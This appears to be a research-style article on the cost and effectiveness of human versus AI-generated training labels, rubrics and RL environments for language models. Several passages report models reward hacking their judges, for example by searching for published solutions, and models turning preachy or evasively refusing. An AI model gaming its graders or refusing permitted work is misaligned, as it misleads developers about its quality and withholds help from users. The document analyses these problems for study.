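The account appears to be wrong that the $614 million was 70% higher than a year earlier. That would make revenue in the first half of 2025 about $361 million. Since revenue for all of 2025 was below $614 million, the second half would have brought in less than $253 million, a steep fall for a company that was growing fast. The figures would make sense if the 70% were a comparison with the previous six months. Revenue would then have been less than $253 million in the first half of 2025, about $361 million in the second half and $614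 million in the first half of 2026.

Mercor's payments to contractors, $410 million in six months, come to about $2.3 million a day, which fits the $1.5 million or more a day that Slashdot reported for November 2025. At $110 an hour, $410 million buys about 3.7 million hours of work, or 143,000 hours a week. That is less than five hours a week each for 30,000 people, or the work of about 3,600 full-time workers in early 2026. If five million experts had shared the money equally, each would have received about 45 cents a day, so the vast majority of Mercor's network can't have been working at any one time.

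Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on "employee salaries". Those salaries cover only Mercor's own staff. Payments to the contractors who make the judgments are a separate and much larger cost, so the ratio doesn't mean that Mercor spends more on machines than on people. After paying contractors, the company had about $205 million left from its revenue in the first half of 2026. If it had spent all of that on inference and salaries in Foody's ratio, inference would have cost $154 million, or 38% of what contractors received. The true figure is probably lower, because Mercor has other expenses, although it could be higher if the company was also spending investors' money.

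The claim still matters for the human share because a vendor that runs models on this scale may use them to produce the data it sells. Some of what developers record as spending on people could therefore be spending on machines. Foody gives no dollar amounts and says only that the inference makes Mercor's team better at its work.

Figures for other vendors are less detailed, and they conflict. Bloomberg, which Zhu and Kang cite, put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, puts it above $1.4 billion. The higher figure might be a strong month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would exceed a growing company's actual revenue for the year. Reuters reported that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, so which company had more revenue that year depends on which figure for Scale is right. Meta has since absorbed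 most of Scale, according to SemiAnalysis.

Estimates of total spending are even less precise. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, writes that each major developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data, citing Time magazine. The article, published on Pin's blog, urges recruiters to enter the market. *Feeding the machine* says there are no good statistics, but cites investors and industry insiders whose rough estimates exceed $10 billion a year, nearly all of it from about five companies. That would average close to $2 billion per company. The two estimates may describe different years, and investors in data vendors benefit if the market looks large.

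### Does labelling cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, but they count only final training runs. Barber and Denain compared spending on environments with a year of research compute. Comparing the two figures directly requires knowing how much research compute goes into final runs.

Final training runs account for a small part of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of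 spending on research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

A vendor's annual revenue is better compared with a developer's annual research compute than with the cost of the developer's final runs, because developers also buy labels for experiments and for models they never release. The table below makes this adjustment, keeping Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 and assuming that final runs were the same fraction of research compute for every developer.

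| Final runs as a share of research compute | Labelling cost relative to compute | Labelling as a share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (final runs only, as in Zhu and Kang) | 3.1 times | 76% |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 0.70 times | 41% |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 0.38 times | 28% |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 0.30 times | 23% |

OpenAI's fraction is the most relevant because it covers the same year and a leading developer. At that fraction, compute costs about 3.4 times as much as labelling. Zhu and Kang's own figures are therefore consistent with compute being the larger expense, although human data's 23% share is still substantial.

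Both parts of the calculation are uncertain. The labelling figure probably includes work for other models, but it may still be too low if Scale's revenue was higher than Bloomberg reported. The estimate for OpenAI relies on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended. As Epoch AI explains, it also rests on the assumption that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years. If OpenAI spread them over three, final runs would be 8% of the total instead of 9.6%. The result also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained largely in 2024 and released in early 2025, but Zhu and Kang's list does not.

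Zhu and Kang also compare the two costs for individual models. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which used about 140,000 training samples. At the assumed $100 each, the samples would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. But according to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, about ten times the cost of the samples. MiniMax may also have paid much less than $14 million for the samples, because the $100 applies only if people labelled every one.

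Developers' accounts provide a check that doesn't depend on vendors' revenue. Epoch AI divides the expenses of three companies into research compute, inference, staff and everything else. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries, offices, human data and all other costs. Even if all of it had gone on human data, that would have been only 71% of spending on research compute. Subtracting staff costs as well gives upper limits of 61% for MiniMax and 26% for Z.ai. Anthropic's limit is the least certain because it comes from press reports, and the $4.1 billion reported as the cost of training models might include some data.

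Compute spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are not directly comparable with research compute. If the estimate of just over $10 billion a year for the whole industry's training data is about right, it equals about a fifth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

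The savings from replacing people are therefore limited. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on human data in 2025, in line with Lu's figure for a major developer, replacing all of it with free machine judgment would have cut its expenses by about 10%.

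## What does machine judgment cost, and does it train models as well?

A machine judge can usually compare two answers for less than five cents, while a person costs a dollar or more. When researchers have compared models trained on each kind of label, the models have mostly performed similarly. But these tests cover short summaries and everyday conversation, and include little expert work. In the recent tests, another model usually decided which trained model did better.

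### From two answers to a reward

In AI feedback, as in human labelling, a model first writes two answers to one prompt. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a typical version of the remaining steps, which they tested at Google, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (The initials stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback.) The developer sends a machine judge the prompt, both answers and a standard, which can be the same instructions a human rater would get. For summaries, Lee and colleagues defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a few sentences each.

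The judge first writes out its reasoning. The developer appends this reasoning to the text, followed by "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token should be 1 or 2. As in Constitutional AI, the developer reads the probability of each. For the two boiler letters, the judge might give "1" a probability of 0.63 and "2" a probability of 0.07, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.70, gives draft A a score of 0.9 and draft B a score of 0.1.

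Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, so the developer asks again with the order reversed and averages the two scores. If draft A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, its label is 0.8.

The reward model then learns from the 0.8. If p is its predicted probability that draft A is better, the loss is

L = −0.8 ln(p) − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.8, which happens when draft A's score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, above draft B's. A contractor's plain choice of draft A would count as a label of 1, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels like this worked much better than rounding each one to 0 or 1. When their judge reasoned before answering, however, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. They got the best results by limiting those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without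 this limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each answer during training. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a score from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9 produces a score of 7.9. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from answers written before training starts and become less reliable as the trained model's answers change. In a test with a small judge, people preferred the directly scored model's summaries to those of a model trained with a reward model 60% of the time.

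Direct scores may also match human labels better than comparisons do. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), scores from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, agreed with human preferences on 79% of summaries and 82% of harmlessness cases, versus 73% and 60% for the same model's comparisons. Position bias probably explains part of the gap, because the comparison figures average the judge's accuracy over both orders of each pair instead of combining its two answers into one label.

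### The price of one comparison

Companies that run models for customers charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens (the standard, the prompt and both answers) and writes 500 tokens of reasoning. The table below shows the cost for two judges. The cheaper one is Qwen-3-32B, an open model, at the July 2026 price given in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). The other is a leading model. Its price is an assumption, and the costs in its column are proportional to that price.

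| | Qwen-3-32B | Leading model (assumed price) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $0.29 | $5 |
| Price per million tokens written | $0.59 | $25 |
| One judgment | $0.0009 | $0.023 |
| Both orders | $0.0018 | $0.045 |
| Both orders, 10,000 tokens written each time | $0.013 | $0.52 |
| 32 judgments, 10,000 tokens written each time | $0.21 | $8.32 |

Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words, which takes a person about six minutes to read, so the fair comparison is with a ten-minute human judgment, which costs $5 to $10. With both orders judged and short reasoning, the leading model costs about 110 to 220 times less than this, and Qwen costs thousands of times less. If the leading model writes 10,000 tokens each time, it costs only 10 to 19 times less. If it also votes 32 times, there is no saving.

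Long reasoning could therefore lower the human share of spending on judgment. The invented run had 5 million AI comparisons at a cent each. At $0.52 each, they would cost $2.6 million, and the human share would fall from 97% to 53% even though people would do the same work.

Developers may not need to pay for that much reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to copy a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, at three levels of effort. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the larger judge, the small ones reached 80 with an average of 43 thinking tokens, 86 with 200 and 89 with 982. For the leading model, writing 982 tokens instead of 500 would raise the cost of one judgment from 2.3 cents to 3.5 cents.

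Repeated votes can also be wasteful. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen judge each pair of chat answers 32 times in random order. Judging about 106,000 pairs cost $1,053, or about one cent a pair, while writing the conversations and answers cost $16. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so a few votes would have settled most pairs. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaging 16 judgments with varied reasoning lowered agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

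Machine judgment has become much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labeling a pair of summaries would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a person. Reading and writing the same number of tokens with Qwen in July 2026 would cost about $0.0006.

Running a judge on every attempt during reinforcement learning can be the larger expense. Liu and colleagues used four eight-chip machines to train a model and another four to run its reasoning judge. They mostly had the judge score attempts one at a time, because comparing every pair in a group of eight takes at least 28 judgments instead of eight. Training with comparisons took about six times as long.

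### Constitutional AI and the first direct test

Constitutional AI has two stages, and the comparisons under 16 principles belong to the second. In the first stage, the developer takes a model trained only to be helpful and gives it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The developer then asks the model to criticise its reply under one of the principles and rewrite it. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the model first agrees to help someone get into a neighbour's wifi. In its critique it points out the invasion of privacy, and in its revision it advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. The first stage provides better answers to compare in the second.

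To test the result, contractors talked with pairs of models and chose the better replies. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The models trained with AI labels for harmlessness were less harmful than those trained with human labels, and about as helpful. But too much training made them preachy, and they began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

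The comparison was also somewhat biased against the model trained on human labels. The contractors who made those labels had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", but for the final test Bai and colleagues told contractors to prefer replies that explained the objection. The model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on, while the developer could rewrite the principles used for AI feedback to match what it wanted. Being able to change the standard without new human labels is an advantage of AI feedback, but the comparison doesn't show that the AI judge's individual decisions were better than people's.

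Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness throughout. Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels more directly, training one model on each for each of three tasks. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 supplied the AI labels, and the trained models were a very small version. People then ranked the models' outputs, with three raters for each of about 2,000 cases.

On summaries, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they split evenly. The figures for helpful dialogue were similar. Raters tend to like longer summaries, and both trained models wrote longer ones than the starting model did. Adjusting for length cut the win rates to 59% and 61%, still two points apart.

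For harmlessness, AI labels did better than human labels. Raters judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. But they judged each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Bai and colleagues' test had the opposite weakness because it penalised evasion. AI labels came out ahead in both tests, which makes the harmlessness result more convincing than either test would alone.

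### Newer tests

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *RLTHF*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the same pairs of answers, labelled either by people or by GPT-4o. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from preference labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model with the starting model on about 4,000 test prompts.

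Human and AI labels worked about equally well for summaries, with win rates against the starting model of 59.4% and 59.2%. For helpful and harmless dialogue, the rates were 51.0% and 49.2%. Chance alone would move each rate by nearly a point, so the gap in dialogue is not clear evidence that human labels are better. Neither kind of label improved dialogue much, since a 50% win rate means no improvement.

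The main results in *RLTHF* show a bigger lead for people, 55.7% against 49.2% on dialogue, but those human labels had been altered using a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained the model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of them for dialogue and 20% for summaries. This raised the dialogue result by 4.7 points, more than the original human labels' 1.8-point lead over GPT-4o's.

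Both of these tests use the same number of labels from each source. But a fixed budget buys far more labels from a machine, so Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal spending. They assumed that a human comparison costs $1.30 and calculated that a synthetic example, including its answers, costs one to two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic examples of helpful dialogue. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion weights at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers.

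At every budget where both were tested, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and then results levelled off or got worse. One model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Gains from human data started slowly but continued as the budget grew. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it didn't catch up on summaries for any of them.

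These results are better evidence about how to spend a data budget than about how well machines judge. In the synthetic data, a recent model wrote the answers and another model labelled them, and training began by imitating the preferred answers. Synthetic data could therefore do better because it contains better answers, even if its labels are no better than people's. Human data would look even worse if each comparison were priced at $5 to $10, the estimate for ten minutes' work, although a careful ten-minute judgment might also be more useful than the older labels in the test.

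"Human data" also covers judgments collected in very different ways. The worst dataset Banerjee and colleagues tried was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Training on it left all three models worse than before. The best, HelpSteer3, contains judgments from annotators who followed explicit guidelines.

The table shows the results that have directly available figures for both humans and AI. The win rates are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and judges differ between rows.

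| Test | Task | Human labels | AI labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries | 73% | 71% | People prefer it to the starting model |
| Lee and colleagues | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% | People prefer it to the starting model |
| Lee and colleagues | Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% | People judge the reply harmless |
| Xu and colleagues | Helpful and harmless dialogue | 51.0% | 49.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet prefers it to the starting model |
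| Xu and colleagues | Summaries | 59.4% | 59.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet prefers it to the starting model |
| Banerjee and colleagues, best result for Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries | 59% | 72% | gpt-oss-20b prefers it to a reference summary |

The three studies are less independent than they seem because they share data. All of them took their human labels for summaries from a dataset that OpenAI collected for a 2020 paper, and used dialogue data that Anthropic published in 2022. Their close results therefore show that machine judges can match the crowdworkers of those years. Developers in 2026 can hire better-paid and better-instructed people, and no public experiment of this kind compares a leading machine judge with such people.

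### Agreement, benchmark scores and trained models

A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), separates two questions about AI feedback: how well the machine's preferences match people's, and how its errors affect training. Researchers often answer the first and draw conclusions about the second. They may also treat a score on a reward-model benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs with known labels, as an answer to both.

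Lee and colleagues measured each step separately. The first row below gives the highest agreement they found between the judge and human labels. The next two rows show how often the reward models picked the answer that people preferred in new pairs.

| | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
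| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Final model trained on AI labels, against human labels | Equal | Equal | Better |

The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on all three tasks than those trained on human labels, yet the final models were as good or better. One reason is that the accuracy test used answers from the same group of raters who wrote the human labels, which favours the models trained on those labels. The raters are also an imperfect standard, since on summaries they agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time, about as often as the AI judge agreed with them.

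A more accurate reward model can produce a final model that people like less. Lee and colleagues tested a short prompt and a detailed one for the judge on summaries. The short prompt led to a more accurate reward model (77.9% versus 74.2%), but people preferred the final model from the detailed prompt 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length).

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar reversal with newer models. A reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project scored higher than a large Qwen judge on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. But when the researchers used its scores to label training data, the trained models became significantly worse, so they chose the Qwen judge.

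Liu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b as the true standard, using it to train smaller judges and to grade the models those judges trained. Two of the small judges agreed with it about equally well, at 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. One had learned to copy the large judge's reasoning, and the models it trained received high grades from gpt-oss-120b. The other had learned only from the final scores, and its models received high rewards from it while their grades from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. The fixed test did not detect this reward hacking because answers that exploit a judge rarely appear in an ordinary set of test pairs.

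When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the most successful model was exploiting weaknesses in the judge, gpt-oss-120b, instead of doing what users asked. The same answers also scored well with GPT-4.1, a different judge used on a public benchmark. A good result from a machine judge is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from people, even when that judge was not used in training.

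This doesn't mean that such results are usually wrong. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had models and people compare a trained model with its original version. A majority of the four machine judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. People preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. People called far more ties, but when they did choose, they picked the trained model about 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the machines. The test was small and the raters were not experts.

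### Where machine labels work, and where nobody knows

The evidence that machine judgment trains models as well as human judgment is strongest for summaries. In Lee and colleagues' test, people found no difference between summaries from models trained on each, and *RLTHF* reports the same result with a newer judge. Summaries suit a machine judge because they are short and can be checked against the original text.

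For training models to follow ordinary instructions, AI feedback also looks about as good as crowdworkers' labels, although Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest that a large set of good human labels can still produce better results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that models trained with its reward model, which learned from both human and AI labels, beat the official versions of the same models on several benchmarks. Instructions with many conditions are harder to judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe that uses a reward model from the same family and no new human labels, left such prompts out of its final stage because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

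AI labels have beaten human ones most clearly on harmlessness. This seems at odds with the advice in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) that AI feedback suits well-defined tasks while human feedback is better for values and subtle context. A likely explanation is that the developers settled the difficult questions when they wrote the principles, which left the AI with a fairly well-defined task, such as applying "choose the less harmful answer" to an obviously harmful request.

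There is very little evidence about expert work. None of the tests above used labels from doctors, lawyers or engineers. The closest is Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, where model-written rubrics matched human ones only when the model had a reference answer. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. They didn't test this recommendation, but it is a sensible precaution given how much harm a biased judge could do in those fields.

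Machine judges are weak on matters of taste for a different reason, which is that creative writing has few facts or requirements they can check, so a bad answer can more easily pass as a good one. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model that exploited its judge scored 90% on a benchmark's creative writing prompts, close to the best models available at the time, but only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Having people read the stories would be a much more informative test.

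*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for asking people to label answers: to extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, to gather evidence about what is true or good, and to let people exercise authority over how the model should behave. A machine judge that agrees with people often enough could serve the first purpose, and perhaps the second. But if people are asked about contested issues such as abortion or immigration because they have a right to a say, a model that predicts their answers perfectly still doesn't give them that say.

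## Why are experts now paid to write tests and scoring guides?

Developers pay for tests and scoring guides because a machine can reuse them hundreds of times. Suppose a model makes 320 attempts at a legal task during training. A lawyer spending 15 minutes on each would take 80 hours to grade them, which would cost $13,200 at $165 an hour, roughly what Mercor's customers pay for an average contractor. If the lawyer instead writes the task and its rubric for $2,000, a machine judge can grade all 320 attempts for another $16, at the five cents each assumed in the invented run. Machine judges are also fast enough for training, which can't update the model's weights until a batch of grades arrives. No developer could find enough lawyers to grade hundreds of attempts every few minutes.

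The saving is worth little if the test gives high scores to bad work. Developers began with maths and code, where this risk is lowest because a program can often check the result.

### Answer keys in place of raters

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, lists the questions used in the model's reinforcement learning on reasoning: 26,000 in maths, 25,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. For a maths problem, the model writes its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program can compare it with the answer key. The science questions are multiple choice. For competition coding problems, a program runs the model's code against hidden test cases. Another 8,000 coding tasks come from real bug reports, each with unit tests that the faulty code fails and a correct repair should pass.

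A rater would have to read each solution and decide whether it is correct, while the checking program tests only the result. DeepSeek therefore left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was hard to check automatically. It also avoided reward models for the questions it kept, because of the risk of reward hacking and the compute needed to retrain them.

People still supplied the standard, but they had already done much of the work. The maths set, for instance, consists of exam and competition problems. In training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times and made 16 attempts at each question per pass, so each answer key was used to grade about 26 attempts on average.

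### A medical rubric, scored

In professional fields, rubrics replace answer keys. HealthBench pairs 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 physician-written criteria. *PRBench* (2025) offers a public collection of expert criteria for law and finance. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes a mixed reward for financial assistants that search large document collections. An automatic measure scores how well the assistant retrieves documents, and a small, fixed set of expert criteria covers the meaning, because experts' time is too scarce for a larger set.

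A medical question published by Gunjal and colleagues shows how such a rubric produces a score, and how it can go wrong. A 65 kg patient has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o turned the reference answer into seven criteria. The table scores two invented answers using the same weights as for the boiler letter. One shows the calculation and recommends all 780 units, while the other is a single sentence recommending 150.

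| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says the blood results call for caution | 0.3 | no | no |
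| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | no |

The dangerous answer gets 2.4/5.3, or 0.45, and the safe one gets 1.0/5.3, or 0.19. If the model produced only these two, training would make the dangerous one more likely. A complete answer would score 1, but training can reinforce it only if the model produces it.

There are at least two ways to reduce this problem. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their tests, perhaps because a judge can recognise that an unsafe dose outweighs correct arithmetic. The drawback is that nobody can see how the judge combined the criteria. The other way comes from Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a paper from the data vendor Surge AI. It divides criteria into required, bonus and penalty:

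reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

With β set to 1 and no bonus criteria, a single penalty for an unsafe dose would cancel everything the working could earn.

### How experts write criteria

The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its weight. The last criterion in the medical rubric originally read "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Gunjal and colleagues meant their pitfall criteria to describe what a good answer does, but this one describes the mistake. A judge that applied it literally would mark it as met for both invented answers, raising the dangerous one's score from 0.45 to 0.62.

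Mehta and colleagues describe a procedure that should catch such errors. The expert grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the machine judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the expert looks for an ambiguity and rewords the criterion. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, a criterion for a poem was "avoid alliteration", and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The expert fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words.

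Experts also have to work out what a user wants. Someone who asks for help with their Spanish might include a fluent summary, in Spanish, of an economics article. A rubric based only on the literal request would give points to a list of beginner's vocabulary, which this user doesn't need. Surge's experts therefore read several models' answers and restate the request in their own words before writing any criteria.

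For its training set, Surge had experts write 1,000 prompts, each with a reference answer and between 10 and 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed every one, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a set like this would cost a developer between $200,000 and $2 million.

### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. It scored 20.4% when trained to imitate experts' answers and 23.9% when trained with rewards from an unguided judge. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it physicians' rubrics instead raised it to 34.8%. The rubrics added about 11 points over an unguided judge but only about 3 over a judge with a reference answer, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any expert standard at all.

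HealthBench also grades models with physicians' rubrics, so training on similar rubrics prepares a model for that kind of grading. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, is a more independent check. Rubric training improved accuracy on it by about 7% in relative terms over training with an unguided judge, a much smaller gain than on HealthBench.

Mehta and colleagues report larger improvements. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of Surge's tasks, mostly business writing, scheduling and other planning. In a separate experiment, they trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, to handle customer support in a simulated company called CoreCraft.

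| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on expert rubrics | New tasks of the same kind (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B on expert rubrics | AdvancedIF, complex instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B on expert rubrics | MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft | New CoreCraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft | τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
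| GLM 4.6 in CoreCraft | Toolathlon, long tasks with software tools | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gains on outside tests are the most convincing, because Surge did not write those tests. On the first test, the trained small model also came within half a point of an untrained model about 60 times its size. But the Qwen figures come from a single training run, so some of each gain could be luck. The experiments also don't show that experts had to write the rubrics. Showing that would require training on the same prompts with model-written rubrics. Surge, which sells expert work, did not report such a comparison.

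Rubrics can also help where answer keys exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise maths solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since an answer key would reward those solutions in full.

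### The market for tasks and environments

Most of what outsiders know about prices comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

The environment is a separate expense. SemiAnalysis puts a simple replica of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which implies a total of at least several million dollars. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good replica of a complex product, such as the workplace chat program Slack, at about $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, which makes these prices easier to justify. Over 200 tasks, the simple website adds $100 to the cost of each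 task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. Coding environments are cheap to set up, so many contain only one task.

Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which a model might, for example, search the web for a published solution or find the repaired code in a later version of the same project. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for such loopholes. Bad environments are also common. A researcher at an AI developer complained that "everyone" uses AI to build buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

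The seller also has to get the difficulty right, since a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. If nobody can tell whether a task is possible, a second expert may have to solve it without seeing the answer.

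More than 35 companies have emerged to meet this demand, according to SemiAnalysis, which believes that Anthropic alone works with over a dozen. Investors are still funding these companies. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta joined one company's funding round in July 2026. Developers are also building more tasks themselves, to keep their plans secret and avoid paying vendors' margins.

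### Is a $2,000 task worth the money?

The best-known argument for expensive tasks comes from Mechanize, which sells them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer spends on one task:

- 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million, cost $7.50.
- 64 attempts in one training run cost $480.
- Five runs, counting both research and production, cost $2,400.

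One task made by a person yields 320 graded attempts. Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer who spends $2,400 running a task would be foolish to spend only $100 making it.

Each number in the estimate is open to question. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, based on the roughly 100,000 per attempt that Erdil and colleagues were seeing on leading tasks in August 2025 and the fivefold growth they expected in a year. At 100,000 tokens, the five runs would cost $480. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output, so it includes any profit margin. That price is right if xAI could have sold the same capacity to customers, but too high if the chips would otherwise have been idle. On the other hand, the estimate omits the compute needed to update the weights after each batch of attempts.

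Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16. With 16 attempts, the compute would cost $120 a run, or $600 over five runs, and the task would yield 80 graded attempts. Still, 64 is reasonable for hard tasks. If a model passes a task 3% of the time, the chance of at least one success is only 39% with 16 attempts, compared with 86% with 64.

DeepSeek's actual costs were far lower. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. Even if all $294,000 had gone to the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run, the cost would have been less than six cents per attempt, or about $1.40 per question. Attempts in 2026 can be much longer, which explains part of the difference from Mechanize's $7.50.

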